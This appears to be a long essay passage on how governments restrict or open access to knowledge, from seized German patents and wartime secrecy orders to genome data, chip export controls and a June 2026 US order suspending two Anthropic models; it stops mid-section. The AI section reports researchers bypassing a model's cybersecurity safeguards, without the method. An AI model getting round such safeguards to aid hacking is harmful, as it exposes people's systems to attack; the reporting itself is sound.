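While Allied scientists were shutting out new German research, the American government let its companies use older German inventions. Under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, it confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents. From 1919 a new organisation, the Chemical Foundation, licensed them to American firms at below-market rates without the German owners' consent. The licences were not exclusive, so several firms could use the same patent.

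In *Compulsory Licensing* (2012), Moser and Voena used this episode to test whether access to foreign inventions makes domestic inventors more productive or lazier. They divided nearly 130,000 American chemical patents into 7,248 narrow categories, 336 of which contained at least one licensed German patent. After the war, Americans patented about 20% more in those categories than in the others. Tariffs and better scientific education also helped American chemistry in these years, but they affected all the categories.

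American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena checked this by using all the confiscated patents that firms could have licensed, not just those they did license, and found that the simple comparison probably understated the effect. They also found no similar increase among French inventors, who could not get these licences.

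The benefits of licensing took years to appear. Firms got most of their licences by 1922, but the largest increase was in patents they applied for from about 1928. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a German gout drug from its patent and failed. The German company BASF had left essential details out of its patent on making ammonia, and American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the method. Judging by its later patents, the chemical company Du Pont learned about four times as much from a licence of its own as from another firm's licence. This comparison is only suggestive, because Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields it was already working on. But it fits what happened with Moderna's vaccine, where permission to use the patents did not give other companies the know-how.

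Scientists also take their know-how with them when they move. When the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933, many chemists went to the United States, and Germany lost their knowledge to a rival. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2014) that American patenting then rose by about 31% in the émigrés' fields.

In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) examined 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930. In fields where Americans had licensed German patents, German inventors applied for about 28% more patents after 1918 than the trend in other fields would predict. According to the incentive argument, confiscation should have discouraged them instead. The increase was largest in fields that had little competition before, so the threat of American competitors may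 have pushed the Germans to invent more.

Some of the additional patents may have been defensive and contained little new. When Baten and colleagues counted only patents whose owners paid to renew them for at least five years, the increase was 17%. Patenting may also have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918. These inventors had already made their discoveries when the government took the patents, and confiscation after a war may do little harm because inventors do not expect it again. They might invest less or keep their methods secret if they expected governments to take every valuable patent, but a single episode cannot test this.

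### Why a country can gain by seizing and lose by closing

The boycott hurt research by closing off new work. The seizure of German patents helped American chemists by letting hundreds of firms use inventions that German companies had controlled. The patents were already public, so the seizure changed who could legally use them. In both cases, researchers did better when they had more access to other people's knowledge.

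A country can still be better off for some time if it seizes a rival's old knowledge and stops exchanging new knowledge. Suppose two countries each make ten discoveries a year, and every discovery leads to one further invention in each country that can use it. With open exchange, each country gets 20 further inventions a year. If they stop sharing, each gets ten. Now suppose one of them also seizes 50 of the other's earlier discoveries, which patents had kept it from using, and gets 50 further inventions. The seizing country is better off for five years, because it takes that long to lose 50 inventions at ten a year. But the two countries together lose 20 a year, so the world is worse off after two and a half years.

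A country that seizes a rival's patents would do even better if it also kept reading the rival's journals. It may not be able to do both for long, because the rival could respond by keeping its next discoveries secret. The United States had little trouble of this kind in the 1920s, when German firms soon returned and resumed patenting there. The boycott was over by the time American patents in the licensed fields rose most.

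The example also assumes that a country cares only about how many inventions it gets. A government preparing for war may care more about its lead over a rival, and could then accept losing some inventions if the rival lost more.

### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm the country's defence. The inventor got no patent until the government lifted the order, and disclosing the invention could mean two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, for about one in 25 of the applications it received. They covered radar, codes and synthetic rubber, among other things. In November 1945 the government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once.

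In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared firms by how many of their wartime patent applications had been placed under secrecy orders. Firms that had received many orders in a field tended to leave it. After allowing for firms' prewar records, his estimates imply that a firm whose applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than a firm with almost no secret applications. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms and firms without government research contracts reacted most. Contractors could at least sell a secret invention to the government, while other firms might have had no customer they were allowed to tell.

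These figures are patent counts, so some firms may have continued inventing but kept the results secret. Gross thinks a real fall in research is more likely, because large firms are usually better placed to rely on trade secrets, yet they changed their behaviour less than smaller firms did.

He also tested whether secrecy held back later inventors. Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. Instead, he used the fact that most secrecy orders ended on the same day, which meant that an invention from 1940 had usually been secret much longer than one from 1945. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely than those from 1940 to be cited later, again relative to public patents of the same age. The difference came mainly from inventions made three or four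 years afterwards and then faded. Secrecy seems to have delayed or prevented a round of follow-up work without making people permanently forget the original inventions. The evidence is incomplete because the Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947.

Du Pont's sales catalogues suggest that secrecy also kept products off the market. About 10% of the new chemical terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues, but almost no terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

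The policy did keep technical information out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This doesn't show that the policy kept the information from enemies or rivals, who could use spies. Klaus Fuchs, for example, gave the Soviet Union the plutonium bomb design when no American library had it, though Gross's study leaves out the atomic bomb patents. The study also can't measure how much secrecy harmed the whole economy, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing fast both before and after the war, and there is no similar set of fields without orders to compare them with.

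The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders, though far fewer. It issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, out of 5.8 million applications. In 2012, after members of Congress raised the idea, it asked for comments on extending the orders to economically important inventions so that American firms could keep the benefits. Business and legal groups objected that American inventors would lose access to technical information too. That objection is consistent with Gross's findings, since the wartime orders withheld inventions from Americans as well as foreigners.

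### The human genome

In the race to sequence the human genome, a public project that gave its results away competed with a company that sold access to its own. Sequencing means finding the order of the chemical units, usually written as letters, that make up a person's DNA. The Human Genome Project, the public effort, began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. American and British laboratories did most of the work, and laboratories in Japan, France, Germany and eventually China also contributed.

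The leaders of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda in 1996 and agreed to post new DNA sequences on an open website within 24 hours. American policy had allowed six months. The new rule stopped laboratories from withholding data while they searched it for discoveries, and it made genes harder to patent, since publication can count against a later claim that something is new.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, adopted its Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights in November 1997. It calls the genome the heritage of humanity "in a symbolic sense" and says the genome in its natural state must not give rise to financial gains. The wording is much weaker than the common heritage rule for the seabed. The declaration is not a treaty and set up no authority, and the phrase "in its natural state" left room for patents on genes isolated in a laboratory.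 The United States, where most of the companies were, was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced a new company, Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. The public project responded by moving its deadline forward to 2003 and promising a draft before then. Celera could download the public data every day and combine them with its own, but the public project could not use Celera's data in the same way. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued until April 2003.

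Celera let anyone look at its data, and academics could use them for free in research. But companies had to pay substantial fees, and anyone who made a commercial discovery from the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera imposed these terms by contract, without needing a patent. The restrictions on each gene lasted only until the public project sequenced it too, which everyone knew would happen by 2003.

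In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (working paper 2010, final version 2013), Williams estimated how much the restrictions reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been under Celera's terms. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

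The public project might have sequenced the more promising genes first, so Williams tested whether research on a gene increased after it became free, and whether genes that stayed under Celera's terms longer did worse than other Celera genes. Signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public project would reach it, which makes the second comparison fairly convincing. Taking her tests together, she concluded that Celera's terms had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%. The gap remained in 2009, six years after the last restriction ended.

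Williams cites a study of genetically engineered mice by Fiona Murray and colleagues, which found an effect of similar size. After DuPont's restrictions on researchers' use of some types of mice ended, citations of papers about those mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to citations of papers about other mice.

Williams did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Celera's restricted genes were about 6% of the total. If they would otherwise have received an average amount of research and each lost a quarter of it, the loss would be at most about 1.5% of research on all genes, and some of that work had probably moved to other genes. If competition from Celera sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by even a few months, the gain could easily have exceeded the loss. Many people at the time thought Celera had sped up the public project, but nobody can say by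 how much. Williams suggested that a government could have got both faster sequencing and open data by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data. Celera ended its subscriptions in 2005 and gave its data to the public.

Gene patents seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched American patent applications to the genes they claimed. They compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, rather than with all unpatented genes, because patented genes had attracted more interest even before they were patented. They also made use of differences in leniency between patent examiners, which make getting a patent partly a matter of luck. Neither method showed any sizeable effect of patents on later research or product development, on average.

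The difference may lie in when researchers encountered the restriction. Users had to accept Celera's terms to get its data, while scientists could study a patented gene without noticing the patent. In a 2005 survey by John Walsh and colleagues, only about 5% of American academic biomedical researchers said they regularly checked for patents. A patent application also makes the sequence public. Researchers had a reason to put off work on Celera's genes because the sequences would be free within two years, while a patent could take most of a career to expire.

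Individual cases can also differ from the average. Myriad Genetics held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer and stopped other American laboratories from selling tests for them. In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that naturally occurring DNA is not patentable, and competitors announced their own tests almost immediately. A patent that had little effect on the number of scientific papers could therefore still harm patients who needed a cheaper test or a second opinion.

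In the dispute over virus data, African governments want manufacturers to sign contracts before seeing any sequences. Celera's experience suggests that such terms can reduce research even if they are temporary and exempt academics. But Celera's users had to negotiate a price they could not know in advance. A standard contract with terms set beforehand should discourage fewer users.

The genome project also bears on whether a country shares knowledge only when it is behind. The United States paid for much of the sequencing and gave the results to everyone, including countries that had contributed nothing. This is some evidence against a simple theory of self-interest, but it is limited because American companies were best placed to use the data, and the main competitor that public scientists wanted to keep from controlling the genome was also American.

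### American and Chinese scientists since 2018

Scientists in the United States and China have been collaborating less, though neither country has imposed a boycott like that of the 1920s. From 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, investigated scientists suspected of hiding foreign funding or jobs, mostly in China. It wrote to universities about roughly 250 people, and more than 100 of them lost their positions.

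For *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The first group's output fell relative to the second's once the investigations began, especially when influential papers were given more weight. The decline was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on Chinese partners. Most of these scientists were never under investigation, so the policy seems to have affected many people besides its targets. But the last two years are hard to interpret because China closed its borders more tightly than most countries during the pandemic.

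In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues studied research in the United States and China. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and more of them went to other English-speaking countries. Scientists in China cited American research less than before, while Americans cited Chinese research as much as they had. The average output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6%, while that of scientists in China did not fall measurably.

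These losses are much smaller than those that Iaria and colleagues found after 1914, probably in part because scientists can now read foreign papers online the day they appear. That also makes the fall in Chinese citations harder to explain, since Chinese scientists did not have to wait 500 days for American journals. They may have chosen to cite American journals less, or had more good Chinese work to cite instead. The separation affects people more than papers, and the German émigrés showed that people carry knowledge that is not in papers. The United States may therefore lose more from discouraging Chinese students than it gains by keeping research from China, since most of that research is published anyway.

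In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China and several other countries from its controlled databases, which include genetic data on individual patients. The human genome sequence remains open to everyone. Privacy and security are better reasons for restricting patients' records than for restricting the sequence, but researchers also need those records to connect genes with diseases. Measuring the effect will take several years of papers.

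### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These controls limit access to equipment rather than knowledge, but they affect research in much the same way if scientists need the equipment for their work.

Economists know more about the cost to American sellers than about the effect on Chinese research. Matteo Crosignani and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The companies cut ties with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and did not quickly find replacements elsewhere. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell relative to similar firms. Share prices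 reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong, and demand for AI chips has since made some of these companies far more valuable.

Lower sales could also reduce American research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, projected in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that American chip companies would cut their research spending by about a quarter if they lost all their sales to China. The projection covers an extreme case and assumes that research spending follows revenue. Companies that can sell every chip they make to other customers would lose much less.

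The effect on Chinese AI is harder to measure because no one can observe how it would have developed without the controls. In December 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model that it reported training on 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had designed to stay within the original limits. Critics saw this as proof that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. Supporters could reply that DeepSeek bought the chips before Washington tightened the rules in 2023, and that its founder had named the chip bans, not money, as the company's main problem. Both could be right, because engineers who are short of chips have a stronger reason to use them efficiently but might still achieve more with a larger supply.

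Comparing Chinese companies would not easily settle this either. Those under the tightest controls are often the most capable, and the Chinese government gives them extra money because of the controls. Some also stockpiled chips or bought smuggled ones. If a study found no drop in their output, the subsidies and smuggling might be the reason.

Even a precise estimate of lost research would not be enough for a government to decide whether to keep the controls. Suppose they delay Chinese AI by a year and American AI by three months. Both countries get useful products later, and countries that buy from either may wait longer too. An official who mainly wants to stop the Chinese army from catching up would still count the nine months gained as a success, but for a hospital in Kenya waiting for a cheap diagnostic model, the controls would only mean a delay.

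## The June 2026 order closing two American AI models to foreigners

American export controls on AI had applied almost entirely to chips until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its newest models. The order lasted 18 days. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so Americans lost access to the models too.

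### From more than 15 countries to none

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It kept the model from the public because attackers could use that skill as easily as defenders. On 2 June it began extending the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements, and for most partners a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was also about to join.

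On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which was available to the public, was the same model with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

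At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes him as requiring the company to get a licence before giving either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). By midnight it had turned both models off for everyone. It said access to its other models would continue, which would include the older Mythos Preview.

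### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed American institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

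On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to organisations that the government had approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at about 20. Two White House offices had asked for the limit because they thought the model was about as capable as Mythos. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others.

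On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic promised the US government early access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government research.

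| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | A few Glasswing partners | The public | Unreleased |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26–30 June | More than 100 approved American institutions | No customers | About 20 approved organisations |
| From 1 July | Approved American institutions, with others to follow | The public, worldwide | About 20 approved organisations, then the public later in July |

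### How a private letter became a ban

Lutnick's order combined three parts of American export law:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that has military uses. Lutnick relied on a section that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
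2. The department can tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, with no period for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department regularly sends these letters to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick cited a rule that allows them when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
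3. The "deemed export" rule covers foreigners inside the United States, though it treats permanent residents like citizens. A German engineer in California who had a green card could therefore have kept using the models, while a German colleague on a work visa could not.

The government never published the letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days after the order took effect. Until then, companies that used the models had to work out their obligations from Anthropic's description and press reports. Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

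Lawyers doubted that using a model counts as exporting it. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model itself stays on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce Department opinions from 2009 to 2014 advising that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

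The first of the government's two possible answers was that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review considered this argument weak because the department does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer may be able to reconstruct the source code from it.

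The other answer concerns the model's output. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that output that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. This would justify blocking dangerous output, but it would justify blocking all output to foreigners only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which was the fact in dispute.

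The order's worldwide reach was another difficulty, because the military-intelligence rule covers particular countries and the order applied to Canadians as well as Russians. Export rules also exempt software that its owner has already published. Anthropic might have argued that this exemption covered Fable 5, but a developer that posts its model for anyone to download would have a stronger claim to it. The government would then have less power over developers that have given up control of their models than over companies that keep models on their own servers, where they can monitor misuse.

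Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the consultation and notice procedure in the 2018 act, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules had also ended without a binding decision, after the government changed the rules.

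### Washington's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the problem. Sacks compared what users could get by bypassing the safeguards to a cyber weapon. According to IAPP, a White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

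Officials also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the order. If the suspicion was right, the group had got into a system that Anthropic offered only to selected partners, which is a different problem from a weakness in the public version. Turning off both models would temporarily address either problem.

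Another official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps in a few weeks. This argument supports a short closure better than a permanent one, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. But Glasswing partners were using Mythos to find and fix flaws, so closing it to them slowed the work that would have made it safe to reopen.

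Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, and that recalling models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

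Anthropic then ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model tested could also produce the report's one working demonstration of an attack, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models. If these results are right, the order did nothing to keep this particular ability from China.

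Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had reason to play the problem down because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors valued it at more than $900 billion. But it also said that government researchers in Lutnick's department had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. According to CEPA, Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the research, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the controls.

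The tests show that the reported bypass did little damage, but they don't rule out a more damaging one later. Anthropic had predicted that someone would eventually find a way to unlock much more of the model. An official who believed that Mythos was far more dangerous than anything else on the market could reasonably treat a small failure as a warning, but would still need to explain why the danger depended on the user's nationality.

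Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national-security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection. The limits on GPT-5.6 partly support his denial, since officials also held back a model from OpenAI, with which they had no such dispute. However, they only asked OpenAI to comply, while Anthropic faced criminal penalties. The government said this was because Anthropic had already refused a request.

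### Britain, Canada, Europe and Asia

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking for British access. A source close to Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Officials said they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. In a *New York Post* story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), one official called an exemption for any single country, even a G7 ally, "completely illogical". Congress had similarly cut Britain off from atomic information in 1946, but this time the ban ended within weeks. Fable 5 returned everywhere at once on 1 July, as the officials had predicted. By then, Mythos 5 had returned only to American institutions.

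Britain could appeal to its work on Fable's safety as well as to friendship. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, had spent the weeks before the launch helping Anthropic look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The order did not take into account that British public money and expertise had helped make the model safer.

*US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier in June. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". He may well be right, but Cohere sells an alternative to American models and stood to gain if customers agreed with him. Prime Minister Mark Carney also warned about relying on American providers, and his warning is harder to attribute to commercial interest.

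The European Commission cautioned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that the United States saw Europe as "an enemy, not as a friend and ally". In France, the centrist presidential candidate Gabriel Attal said an AI war had begun, and his left-wing rival Jean-Luc Mélenchon said France must not become a "digital colony of the US", according to The Edge Singapore.

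President Emmanuel Macron sought a compromise at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June. He led talks with other leaders and AI executives about giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reported that these partners could be countries or companies. The White House said only that it was in communication with its allies and still addressing its security concerns.

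In Asia, the order raised the same problem for India, Japan and South Korea, which Anthropic had included in Project Glasswing ten days earlier. Japan could take it up at the G7, but India and South Korea are not members. Many Asian companies are also ordinary customers of American AI. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, has a deal to provide Anthropic's models to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. A similar order would require the company to withdraw the affected models from nearly all of them.

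The allies' best argument was about cyber defence. Hospitals, banks and power companies in different countries run much of the same software, so an unfixed flaw in a French or Japanese program may also expose Americans. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the order cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. The damage was probably limited, because Mythos 5 was three days old and Anthropic had left its earlier models running. A year-long ban would have done much more harm, because foreign defenders would have had to rely on older models while attackers' tools improved.

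### Was nationality a sensible test?

The government wanted to stop people from using the models to break into computers. Nationality is a poor guide to who would do that. Suppose a model has 100 million foreign users and 100 million American ones, and that one foreigner in 100,000 and one American in 200,000 would misuse it. Barring foreigners stops at most 1,000 people who would misuse the model, leaves 500 Americans who would, and cuts off 99,999,000 harmless users.

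The nationality test works better against foreign intelligence services. Nearly all of their officers are foreign, and American police cannot easily arrest them, whereas an American hacker can go to prison. But Anthropic already refused to serve anyone in China, so a Chinese officer who wanted to use Fable 5 would have had to lie about their location, and could have lied about their nationality too. If the company cannot check nationality, a ban on foreigners mostly excludes those who report theirs truthfully.

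Compliance would have been hard to check. The R Street Institute argues that export controls depend on physical checkpoints, such as serial numbers and inspections, which software lacks. The company would need proof of each user's nationality and would have to trace indirect use of its models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the example of an American business with a model built into its internal tools. If a foreign contractor uses one of those tools, or the tool automatically passes the contractor's request to the model, that may count as an export.

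In the 1990s Netscape could meet the encryption rules by giving foreigners a weaker product. Anthropic had already made a weaker product, Fable 5, so that it could offer the model to the public without most of its hacking ability, but the order treated Fable 5 the same as Mythos 5. Two weeks later Lutnick released Mythos 5 first, although it was the more dangerous version. That makes sense only if he trusted a short list of known users more than he trusted Fable's safeguards.

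It also meant he had given up nationality as the test for individuals, since access now depended on a person's employer. Vetting organisations suits the risk better, because an organisation can control its staff's access, keep records and be removed from the list if something goes wrong. Anthropic had been vetting organisations in Project Glasswing before the order. The main difference was that Anthropic's list included foreign institutions and the government's did not. A Toronto hospital network with excellent security was still excluded because it was in Canada.

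The government probably chose nationality as the criterion more because of the law than because of the danger. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary tests of new models and, as Axios noted, explicitly barred mandatory licensing. The government had no obvious power to stop an American company from selling a model to Americans, but it could restrict exports quickly and privately. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argued that officials knew barring foreigners would take the models off the market for everyone, and that they had in effect created a licensing system. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, reports his view that safety advocates had wanted licensing, but not an arbitrary version imposed after release.

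If Hashim is right, the order worked as a recall, and its unfairness to foreigners was partly a side effect of using export law. This partly defends the officials' motives, but it is also a reason to write a law that openly allows recalls, because using export controls for this purpose offends allies even when the government's real concern is the product. The order would also have left Americans with a model the government thought unsafe if Anthropic had been able to check passports.

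### Needing one government's permission

Jade Leung, who became Starmer's AI adviser, had predicted something like the order in a 2019 doctoral thesis. According to Key, Leung expected governments to restrict AI companies through export controls, as the United States had done with satellites and cryptography. Britain was used to depending on the United States in defence, since it needs American technical support for its Trident nuclear missiles. Key thought the order pointed to a different kind of dependence, in which countries that already rely on American companies are also locked out of some of those companies' technology.

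Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few foreign businesses had come to rely on it. A country that had built a model into its hospitals and tax offices would have much more to lose, and the threat of withdrawal would give Washington influence over that country even if Washington never acted on it. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and each new supplier outside the United States would weaken that influence.

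The end of the order did not return Anthropic to its situation on 2 June, when it was choosing Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. On 30 June the company was still working with the US government on when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5. It made its new promises of early access and information only to the US government.

News emerged in September that Anthropic had not offered Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1, the next version, although the June order was no longer in force. A foreign government needs the company's agreement as well as Washington's tolerance, and if the company makes no offer, there is no order to appeal against. The following version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is open to cyber defenders and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted.

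## American, Chinese and United Nations offers on AI

The June 2026 order showed foreign customers that they could lose access to an American model overnight. Other countries could also look to China, which was giving away powerful models and founding an international organisation, or to the United Nations, which was setting up a scientific panel and an annual meeting. All three offers come with limits, and those on the American and Chinese offers grew during 2026.

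### Exports without shared rules

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race that the United States must win. It proposes selling the "full stack" of chips, models, software and applications to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, arguing that countries that can't buy from America will buy from its rivals. An executive order issued the same day invited groups of companies to propose export packages, which the government could support with loans and diplomacy. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* supports the plan's reasoning about rivals, arguing that America's lead gives it only a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to influence how AI spreads.

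The plan offers customers access but no part in making the rules. It says that international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies have influenced them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, though, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would build an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

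American officials argued at a UN meeting in July 2026 that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. A few weeks earlier, the US government had taken two American models off the market with a private letter, so it evidently accepts some restrictions on AI as long as it imposes them itself.

The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and the materials used to make them. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) lists 24 members, including Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Most have something the American AI industry needs, such as chipmaking machines, minerals or money.

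The Action Plan encouraged open-weight models because they could become the standard that businesses and researchers around the world build on, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their best models closed. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) attributes this to security and to the technology's importance for the American military. It names the chipmaker Nvidia, which has released an open model called Nemotron 3.5, as an exception among American companies.

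### Who may buy or rent American chips

American policy on chips has changed direction several times since January 2025:

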